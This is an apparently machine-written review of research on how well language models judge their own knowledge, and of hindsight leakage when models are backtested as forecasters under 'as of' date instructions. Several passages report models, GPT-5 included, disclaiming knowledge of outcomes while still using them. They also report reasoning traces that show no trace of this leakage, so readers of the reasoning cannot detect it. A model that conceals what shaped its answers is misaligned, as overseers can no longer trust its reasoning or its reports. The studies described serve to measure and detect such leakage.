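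FinDendro contains 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the value first published, even if officials later revised it. Numerical questions offer four values, spaced about one typical monthly change apart, and questions about the Federal Reserve offer "raised", "lowered" and "unchanged". The model answers with a single letter and cannot use tools.

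There are three tasks. For inflation in June 2023, where the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, they work as follows:

1. The value task asks what inflation was.
2. The value-and-claim task offers each figure twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. One wording asks the model to recall the figure and to say so if it doesn't know. The other asks it to predict the figure and to say whether it already knows the outcome.
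3. The dated prediction repeats the "predict" wording, but first tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

A model could do well without remembering anything, for example by choosing the value closest to the previous month's. This works for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers measured knowledge only on the other 1,007. "Unchanged" is the right answer for the Federal Reserve in 78% of months, so they averaged the accuracy for the three outcomes, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" a score of one third. With these controls, chance accuracy is

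(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The researchers also estimated two boundaries for each model. The knowledge boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above

C + ½(B − C)

where C is chance and B is the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. A model that scored 0.67 for those years would reach its boundary when its accuracy dropped to 0.47. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the share of facts the model claims to know stays above half its level for 2015 to 2020.

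### What the models claimed

The table gives results for six models. The claims come from the "recall" wording. The last two columns show how often each model chose the right value in the separate value task, for facts it had claimed to know and for facts it had said it didn't.

| Model | Right overall | Claims to know | Right on claimed facts | Right on disclaimed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
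| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o get many more facts right than they claim to know. The small Qwen models claim to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy is not far above chance.

GPT-5's gap is smaller than it looks, partly because its accuracy is measured on the 1,340 controlled facts and its claim rate on all 2,226. The paper's breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its right answers must also have been guesses. It was right 33% of the time about facts from after its knowledge boundary, where it presumably remembered very little. If it guessed equally well wherever it had no knowledge, it would need to know about 64% of the facts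 to score 76%, since 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.33 ≈ 0.76. That is about 19 points more than the 45% it claimed to know, half the original gap of 38.

The boundaries show how well the claims follow the decline in knowledge over time.

| Model | Knowledge boundary | Claim boundary | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Oct 2024 | Sep 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Jul 2024 | None |
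| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 |

GPT-5 does very well here. It disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the controlled facts up to its boundary and nearly all of them afterwards. Llama kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen close to chance. With the thresholds lowered from a half to a third, Llama's gap was still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so GPT-4o's close match in the table may result from the choice of threshold.

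The paper concludes that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they believe to be their cutoff. This could explain part of Llama's result, but Llama stops claiming knowledge three quarters before the cutoff date it states, and GPT-4o stops two quarters before its own. Familiarity with a subject might also contribute to these claims. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that models seem to judge whether they know an entity through a mechanism separate from those that retrieve facts about it. A model might recognise "US unemployment rate" as a familiar subject and claim to know the figure for a month it had read almost nothing about.

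The claims contain information about more than dates. When the researchers compared only facts from the same period, GPT-5 was still 18 points more accurate on the facts it claimed to know, and GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate. For Qwen3 8B, the difference was 6 points and could be due to chance. But the comparison mixes different kinds of fact, so a model could produce much of the difference by claiming to know interest-rate decisions and saying it doesn't know share prices.

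### A high threshold for "I know"

The paper's title is too strong for GPT-5. When GPT-5 says it knows something, it is right 95% of the time, so it evidently has some ability to tell what it knows. It may only require high confidence before it says "I know".

Suppose a model is 60% sure of one option in four and divides the other 40% among the rest. In the value task it should obviously choose the option it favours, and it will be right 60% of the time. Whether it should also claim to know the answer depends on how bad a false claim would be. If a correct claim earns one point, a false claim loses c points and a disclaimer earns nothing, claiming is worthwhile when the model's confidence p satisfies

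p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 9, the model should claim knowledge only when it is more than 90% sure. At 60%, a claim would lose three points on average, so the model should say that it doesn't know. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, so a model that is 60% sure should say that it knows.

Now suppose the model faces 100 questions, and its confidence is always accurate.

| Questions | Confidence in the best option | Claim with a 90% threshold | Right answers |
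|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | Knows | 38 |
| 60 | 60% | Doesn't know | 36 |

The model in this example gets 74% of the answers right and claims to know 40% of them. It is right on 95% of the answers it claims to know and 60% of the rest. These numbers are very close to GPT-5's, although the example model judges its own reliability perfectly. If its confidence threshold for claiming to know an answer were 50%, it would claim to know all 100 answers and would appear to over-claim, even though its knowledge would be the same. The difference between accuracy and claim rate is therefore a poor measure of self-knowledge.

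Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the effects of sensitivity and threshold on a claim rate. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the threshold is how confident they must be to say yes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the theory to language models and estimates the threshold separately. A simpler check is the false-alarm rate, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) defines as how often a model says it knows when its answer is wrong. The FinDendro figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 9% for GPT-5 and 39% for Llama on the controlled facts. GPT-5 claimed to know about 56% of the facts it got right, and Llama about 68%. So Llama has a lower threshold, but it is also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

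A single score can hide this distinction. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer difficult questions and then say yes or no to whether they knew how to solve them. A model scores a point if it says yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. A model that got only 10% of the questions right could score 90% by always saying no.

Some of FinDendro's own results support the threshold explanation. GPT-4o claimed to know 20% of the facts under the "recall" wording and 33% under the "predict" wording, and Llama's rate rose from 48% to 63%. The facts were the same, so the wording must have affected how readily the models claimed knowledge. A likely reason is that only the "recall" wording explicitly invites the model to say it doesn't know. But GPT-5's rate hardly changed, from 38% to 39%.

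The explanation fits the Qwen models much less well. They were right on 38% to 40% of the facts they claimed to know and 30% to 31% of the others, so a stricter threshold would probably not have made their claims reliable. Even so, these results may be weak evidence about their capacity for self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that researchers can't judge how well a model monitors its answers without accounting for how good it is at the task. A model that remembers almost none of the figures has few opportunities to show that it can recognise the ones it does remember.

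FinDendro can't show whether GPT-5 is applying a high threshold, because it collects only one response per prompt and no measure of confidence. Thousands of single responses are enough for a reliable average, but they don't show whether GPT-5 was 60% or 99% sure of Intel's share price. A better test would ask the model for a probability or vary the stated penalty for a false claim. If the threshold explanation is right, a lower penalty should make GPT-5 claim to know more facts, starting with those it is most likely to get right.

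Whatever the explanation, researchers can't prevent hindsight leakage in a backtest by keeping only the facts a model says it doesn't know. Up to GPT-5's knowledge boundary, this filter would keep 46% of the controlled facts, and GPT-5 was right on 75% of those. A model may honestly be too unsure to say it knows an outcome and still have information about it.

### Recognising a figure and recalling it

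The value task is also easier than what most people mean by knowing a figure, because the model only has to pick the answer from a list. GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51 from the options. It might not have been able to produce that number without seeing it first.

Other studies have found a large difference between recognition and recall in language models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 2,150 facts with ten questions each, and found that even models that had stored nearly all of the facts could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reversing a question, so that the model had to go from the answer back to the subject, made recall harder but did not affect recognition. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning reduced a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8, while its multiple-choice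 accuracy hardly changed. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Gekhman and colleagues, in which a model ranks the correct answer first but fails to produce it even after very many attempts.

Rough knowledge is often enough for FinDendro too, because the options are about one typical monthly change apart. If Intel's share price usually moved by $4 in a month, the options might be $51.51, $55.51, $59.51 and $63.51. A model that remembered only that Intel was trading in the mid-fifties could choose correctly and still be right when it said that it didn't know the exact price.

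The results by type of fact fit this account. GPT-5 was right on 59% of share prices but claimed to know only 5%, and GPT-4o was right on 33% but claimed to know none. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have no exact figure to remember, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four of the larger models. Llama was the exception on economic figures, where it claimed to know more than it got right (53% against 32%). Models may therefore under-claim much less on elections or sports results than on prices, but a test limited to US finance can't show how much less. An open-ended version of FinDendro would help to separate the explanations. If GPT-5 could write "$55.51" unaided and still denied knowing it, recognition could not explain the denial.

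### From judging to hedging or searching

FinDendro requires a value in every response, so it doesn't test how a model acts on its uncertainty. In ordinary use, the model can also answer with a warning, decline to answer, or search. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the model's confidence. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to search, and search reliably finds the right answer, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 90%. A high threshold for "I know" is then useful because it leads the model to search more often when it is only fairly confident.

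Developers set this threshold partly through written instructions. The Fable 5.1 prompt instructs the model to say when it can't verify a specific figure or name, and to say it doesn't know, instead of guessing, when it has no real basis for one. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated two months later, omits both instructions but keeps a more general one, to flag anything the model isn't certain of and suggest turning on web search. Neither prompt specifies how certain the model must be to answer without a caveat. The prompts also reveal little about how Anthropic wants a model to behave when it can search, because the published versions are ones Anthropic uses in some chats with search turned off. One exception is the Opus 5 prompt's notice about export controls, which tells the model to check for newer information if it can.

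Models seem to have difficulty hedging about events just after their cutoff. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work by Amayuelas and colleagues in which models failed to hedge on events near their cutoff. The newer study's 3,000 questions include some about events after the cutoff, invented names and obscure facts. It scores a model's restraint separately from how often the model makes false statements without qualification. This is sensible because a model that refused every question would be useless even though it made no false statements.

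FinDendro also can't test whether a model's facts are out of date, because every question gives a date. A model can be justifiably certain that it correctly learned the name of a company's head even if someone else now has the job.

### Claims under a declared date

FinDendro's dated prediction shows that a model's claims can easily change while its answers stay the same. The table compares the "predict" wording with and without the instruction to assume an earlier date.

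| Model | Claims to know the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

When GPT-5 was told to assume that it was 31 December 2020, it again denied knowing Intel's January price and "predicted" $55.51. It labelled 99% of its answers for the period up to its knowledge boundary as predictions, and 82% of those were right. After the boundary its accuracy was 39%, which is a better indication of how well it can forecast these figures. Backtesting GPT-5 only on the earlier period would therefore make it look about twice as good at forecasting as it is.

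The instruction asks the model to answer as it would have on the earlier date, when nobody knew the outcome, so a model that says "I do not know" is doing what the user asked. The drop in claims from 39% to 1% therefore isn't evidence of poor self-knowledge. DeepSeek's claims rose, which suggests that it didn't follow the instruction. GPT-5 followed the instruction in its claims but not in its choice of values, which is a problem for a backtest. Other studies of as-of instructions have examined this pattern in more detail.

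A point-in-time model, trained only on text available before a fixed date, should avoid the problem because it has never seen the outcomes. Qian and colleagues tested eleven such models from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. The models often chose the first option whatever the question, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the candidate values. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after the cutoffs, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These models are very small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and they seem to have learned almost none of the figures. The test therefore can't show whether a large model with a strict cutoff would make honest claims about what it knows.

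## Asking a model to answer as of an earlier date

Researchers can test a model's forecasts on events that haven't happened yet, but they may wait months or years for the results. A backtest on past events gives results the same day, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. A simple way to try to avoid this problem is an as-of instruction, which tells the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. These instructions change models' answers far more reliably than they remove the influence of later information. If they did remove it, researchers could use decades of elections and market movements as test questions, and economists could simulate what people expected before a crisis.

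### How remembered outcomes inflate a score

Hindsight leakage can change a score a lot even if the model remembers only a few outcomes. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

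Suppose a model that has memorised none of the outcomes answers 100 yes/no questions. It gives one answer a 70% probability each time, and that answer is right on 70 questions. Its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Now suppose it has memorised 20 of the outcomes and gives the right answer a 99% probability on those questions. Its score on them is almost zero, so its average drops to about 0.8 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17. To score that well without memorised outcomes, it would have to be right about 79% of the time and assign matching probabilities.

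Real comparisons often depend on smaller differences. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The model answered those questions before their outcomes were known. In a backtest, an equally able model could close the gap by remembering a fifth of the outcomes, since 0.8 × 0.101 ≈ 0.081.

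### Not knowing, not saying and not using

A model has no knowledge of an outcome if nothing in its trained network records it. If the outcome is recorded, the model can leave it out of the answer and any written reasoning but still use it in the forecast. The model hasn't used the outcome if its forecast is the same as it would have been without that knowledge.

A backtest is sound only if the model has no information about the outcomes or doesn't use it. A prompt can't remove that information, because it leaves the trained network unchanged, but it can stop the model from stating it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports that GPT-5, when given an earlier date, almost stopped claiming to know outcomes but chose the right values about as often as before. In small models, stating an earlier year often doesn't even change the verb tense.

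Ignoring a known outcome is harder. If a model knows that an unlikely event happened, it should still give the low probability that seemed right beforehand, perhaps 15%. Overcorrecting to 1% would also be wrong. The model has no record of what it believed before it learned the outcome, so it can't compare its answer with that.

Stricter wording may not stop a model from using knowledge from after the given date. The prompt in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tells the model to list each fact it will rely on, give the date it first became public, and leave out anything it is unsure about. This could filter the facts the model lists, but a remembered outcome can still affect the final probability without appearing in the list.

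### How well prompted cutoffs work

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested as-of instructions on three sets of questions. They gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o two versions of the instruction and averaged the results.

| Set | Questions | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
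| Counterfactual | 689 | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

In the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chose between an answer that fitted its real knowledge and one that fitted the earlier date. The instruction succeeded if it made the model change its answer. In the semantic set, the model wrote a definition, and the instruction succeeded if it moved the definition closer to the older meaning. This standard is lenient because a small shift is enough.

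The factual questions may be easier because they don't require the model to suppress much. Plenty of text from 2022 names Joe Biden as president, so the model can recall that fact even if its training data also covers the 2024 election. The Olympics question depends on an event it doesn't mention, the pandemic, which moved the Games from 2020 to 2021. The model has to reject "2021" because it depends on something that happened after 2018, and work out 2020 from the four-year cycle. If it answers immediately, it will probably give the year that appears most often in its training data. Random choices would succeed about half the time, so a rate of 19.2% means the models mostly gave the answer that reflects later events.

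Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. However, asking an ordinary model to reason can make it do worse. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a filtered version of the same questions and found that "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning leads the model to recall later events.

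Their own prompts have the model write much less. It restates its cutoff in a short sentence, recalls relevant facts from before that date, and answers. This raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66.4%. They also named 900 historical events and asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. The new prompts raised average success from 72.0% to 89.5%.

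Failure rates can be much higher when the question has no suitable answer from the earlier date. In *ExAnte* (2025), GPT-4o gave the exact date the Costa Concordia ran aground in January 2012, although its instructions set an earlier cutoff. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude and GPT-4o revealed knowledge from after the cutoff in 64% to 84% of cases.

### Testing whether the model still uses the outcome

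A model may have learned that the Games took place in 2021 and still answer "2020" to the Olympics question because the user evidently wants that answer. To find out whether that information affects its forecasts, researchers have to compare them with those of a model that wasn't trained on it.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcome came before every model's cutoff for 201 of the questions and after every model's cutoff for the rest. If the instruction worked, the models should score about the same on both groups.

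Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, apparently without the instruction. Adding the instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because so many people write about elections and wars.

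Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap, because two models scored differently on the same questions. The last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. On questions about that quarter, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), even though GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about.

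Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the leakage. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067.

This may not conflict with the success of reasoning models on the Olympics type of question. A model can work out which year people expected in 2018, but it can't easily work out what probability it would have given to an event whose outcome it knows. Reasoning models may also remember more outcomes, which would widen their gap even if they followed the instruction as well as other models. Li and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning teaches models to write reasoning that follows the instruction but still leads to the remembered answer. That is possible, but they didn't test different training methods.

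### Economic figures that models recall anyway

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. The table shows how often the model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5%, excluding quarters for which it refused to answer.

| Where the instruction appeared | Up to 2010 | From 2011 | Refusals from 2011 |
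|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

The result for the system prompt alone is striking, since GPT-4o's accuracy after its real cutoff was only 40%. Repeating the instruction in the user's message made the model refuse most of the later questions, so it doesn't ignore all such instructions. This isn't much of an improvement for a backtest, because it leaves 13 forecasts out of 51, and the model's refusals determined which ones.

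They also asked for the level of the S&P 500 share index on particular days, telling the model to use nothing after the day before. The average error was 0.81% before the model's real cutoff and 17.2% after it. The small error before the cutoff is weak evidence of leakage, because a model that just repeated the previous day's level from memory would do about as well. The direction of the change is stronger evidence, because the model got it right 69.6% of the time before the real cutoff and 42.2% afterwards.

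The paper also argues on theoretical grounds against relying on any such prompt. A correct forecast under an as-of instruction may come from good reasoning or from recall of the outcome, and a wrong one may be a real error or feigned ignorance. Because the output fits either explanation, it can't show what a model trained only on earlier text would have said.

This argument is convincing for one model's answers taken alone. If researchers add an assumption, such as that questions from before and after the cutoff are equally hard, they can estimate the average leakage, as Li and colleagues did, but they still can't correct an individual forecast.

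Hiding names and dates works poorly too. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the right quarter from an earnings call with names, numbers and places removed. Across many calls, it named 66% of large companies and 31% of small ones. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested newer models, and every commercial one recognised masked companies more than 40% of the time, the limit the researchers had set in advance. But a model can recognise a company without remembering what its shares did next, and the study found signs that recognition did not explain the models' trading results.

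### Other ways the future gets in

Besides the model's memory, the choice of questions can also give away answers, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a researcher running a backtest in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if she were still alive in 2025, the question would have no answer yet and couldn't be used. A forecaster who knows the date of the backtest can therefore deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

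Search tools can also leak later information, even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date became strongly linked with it only in January 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and the search engine's current ranking may also favour old pages that later became important.

Paleka and colleagues also warn against relying on stated cutoffs. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and when asked for the date Biden met Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers put a cutoff of November 2023 in the system prompt, it correctly answered 15 November. The first answer may have left out something the model had learned in training. The researchers note that they can't confirm this, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October and the date could have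 been a guess.

The researchers' safest remedy is to use only questions whose outcomes came after the model's release date. The trained network can't contain information from after that date unless the provider updates it, although the system prompt can. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, this rule would discard about ten months of questions. They suggest that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough, though GPT-3.5 Turbo would have needed about seven.

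### Statistical tests for leakage

Instead of trying to prevent leakage, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test for it. They give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer "unknown". They measure recall as

L = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. A value near 1 means that the model commits itself to a direction with no news to base it on. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

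Separately, the model reads a headline and makes a forecast, F, of the next day's return. The researchers then fit

return = a + bF + cL + d(F × L) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts are more accurate where the model has memorized more, which suggests leakage. For news headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in L strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. For forecasts of company investment based on earnings calls, the figure was about 12%.

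The effect disappeared after the model's cutoff, which the researchers treat as confirmation. This check is weaker than it looks, because L is close to zero for nearly every company after the cutoff, which leaves little variation to produce an effect. A positive d could also have another cause. Models probably remember days with dramatic news best, and dramatic headlines may be easier to interpret even without memory.

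The test is still useful because it takes little compute and works on old data, if the researcher can see the model's probabilities. But a negative result can't rule out leakage, since a different prompt might reveal more. For example, GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's monthly price change right 73% of the time when given only the date, and 84% when Lopez-Lira and colleagues also supplied the two previous months' prices.

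### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The most reliable way to rule out hindsight leakage is to collect forecasts before the events happen. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, does this continuously. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic figures, share prices and conflicts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects estimates of economic statistics before their official release. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four leading models commit to probabilities for all 104 matches.

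Models have improved quickly on these tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

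Another objection is that a model can score well on ForecastBench by copying other people's forecasts. For market questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. Using questions whose outcomes are still unknown rules out hindsight leakage, but it doesn't rule out copying.

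Waiting for outcomes is also slow. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) offers a compromise, with 287 questions set at 1 July 2026, after the pre-training cutoffs of all the models tested. This gives quick results, but post-training could have added later information, and the questions will be unusable for models with newer training data.

### Training models on text from before a date

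There are two main ways to build a series of point-in-time models, each with a later cutoff than the one before. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve separate models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Pre-training each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on a single A100 chip. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one model on text in date order and saved a copy after each year's text.

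Fine-tuning data must also exclude later events, because an example written in 2024 could mention the pandemic to a model whose knowledge is supposed to end in 2018. Kelly and colleagues removed about 15% of their largest set of instruction examples, mostly to exclude later events and text in other languages. The DatedGPT team wrote new examples from each year's documents.

The largest of these models were trained on historical text. The table includes talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026), and two models that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish text from before 1918, lists as earlier work.

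| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 2013 to 2024 |
| PIT-4B (Kelly and colleagues) | 4 billion | 1 trillion | 2013 to 2024 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | Before 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |

PIT-4B clearly improves on earlier models with recent cutoffs. The next table compares the 2024 version with the older ChronoGPT and two of Google's ordinary Gemma 3 models. It gives accuracy on HellaSwag (everyday situations) and ARC-easy (school science), and the average over seven tests that include these two.

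| Model | Everyday situations | School science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 43.9% | 52.5% | 48.9% |
| PIT-4B | 72.2% | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% |

According to the paper, a model can avoid leakage while losing "very little" performance. This seems optimistic, since PIT-4B does about as well on average as an ordinary model a quarter of its size. But a likely reason for the gap is that PIT-4B's pre-training used only one collection of web pages. Missing recent text can't be the reason, because this version's training data runs to December 2024.

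In a stock-picking test, PIT-4B earned a better return for its risk than ChronoGPT. It also did about as well as versions of the same model trained on the whole period, which should have done better if hindsight leakage were important. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) likewise found only modest leakage in predictions of stock returns. Both studies used the models to turn news into lists of numbers for a separate statistical model. Leakage may matter more when a language model makes the trading decisions itself. In *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), ordinary models' gains dropped by more than 15 percentage points outside their training period, while the gains of commercial point-in-time models remained stable.

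Some later information could still get into these models. Website owners may edit a page without changing its publication date, so the date when a crawler saved the page is a safer guide to the age of its text. Post-training could also introduce later information. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page says the developers used a language model as a judge when they trained the chat version. If the judge was a modern model, its preferences could have passed on some modern assumptions, though probably few facts. The developers also trained a modern model of the same size with the same amount of computing, so researchers can separate the effects of old text from those of a small model.

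Point-in-time models are therefore well suited to studying what someone could have predicted from the text of a particular period. They can't show how well GPT-5 or another leading model forecasts, because they are different and much weaker models. To test a leading model's forecasts, researchers still need questions from after its release.

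## Why models give superseded facts as current

Most users want the newest fact and sometimes get an older one, whereas researchers who backtest a model want it to ignore what it learned about later events. A model that gives the older fact may never have learned the newer one, or it may have learned both. Even some of the strongest models of 2026 sometimes give the older fact when they have learned both, and a user can't tell from the answer whether the model had learned the newer one.

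### Three errors that look alike

If a model names the wrong person as the holder of an office, there are three likely reasons:

- The office changed hands after the model's training data ended. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 7B Chat named Tom Wolf. Its data ran to September 2022, and Josh Shapiro replaced Wolf in January 2023.
- The model learned about the newer holder but still names the older one. Olaf Scholz succeeded Angela Merkel as German chancellor in December 2021. A model with data up to December 2023 must have read a great deal about Scholz, but it might answer "Merkel" to a plain question and "Scholz" to one that mentions 2023.
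- The answer was never true. Llama 2 named Bilić as the 2026 coach of NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian football club, though he isn't in the record of its coaches. It may have confused the club with Lokomotiv Moscow, which Slaven Bilić did coach.

The German example is hypothetical. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) recorded the two Llama 2 answers in *The Geometry of Forgetting*.

One answer can also combine two of these errors. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of Paris Saint-Germain instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left in December 2020, so the model's data should have included a later coach. But naming that coach would still have been out of date, because Luis Enrique arrived in 2023, after the data ended.

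Search can help with all three errors, but a date in the question helps only if the model has learned the newer fact.

### How repetition can outweigh recency

A model's training data covers an office's whole history, and nothing in pre-training marks the latest holder as the current one. Suppose one person runs a company for eight years, a successor takes over nine months before the data ends, and people write 100 pages a month that name whoever is in charge. The data then has 9,600 pages naming the former head and 900 naming the new one. A model that answered in proportion to these counts would name the former head 91% of the time. Training data also covers its last few months thinly, which would raise that share further.

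Weighting recent pages more heavily helps less than one might expect. If a page's weight halved with each year of age, the former head would still lead by about 1,025 to 700. If coverage is steady and the former head served for a long time, the new head leads only when the weight halves in less than the time since the change, here nine months.

When a question specifies the latest year, the relevant pages are those that mention that year. If 800 of them name the newer head and 100 name the older one, a model that answers in proportion to those pages gives the newer head 89% of the time. Models don't count pages, but we would expect roughly this result if they recall facts from the combination of a subject and a year, as Niwa and colleagues found.

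Zhao and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pre-trained models can't determine which of their time-sensitive facts to use, even when the right one was in their training data. To test this, they used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They improved Llama 2's answers for 2022 by fine-tuning it on questions it could already answer correctly some of the time, so the improvement probably came mostly from using newer facts it already had.

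### Models that have learned both facts

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this failure parametric temporal conflict, where "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the trained network. From Wikidata, a public database, they collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person directly succeeded another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach.

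Researchers asked four open base models a plain question, "Who is the [role] of [organisation or country]?", and a dated one, "As of [date], who was the [role] of ...?" The date always fell within the later officeholder's term. For each question, they compared the probabilities of the earlier and later officeholders' names, averaged over tokens so that long names had no disadvantage. A case counted as a conflict if the earlier name was more probable after the plain question and the later name was more probable after the dated one.

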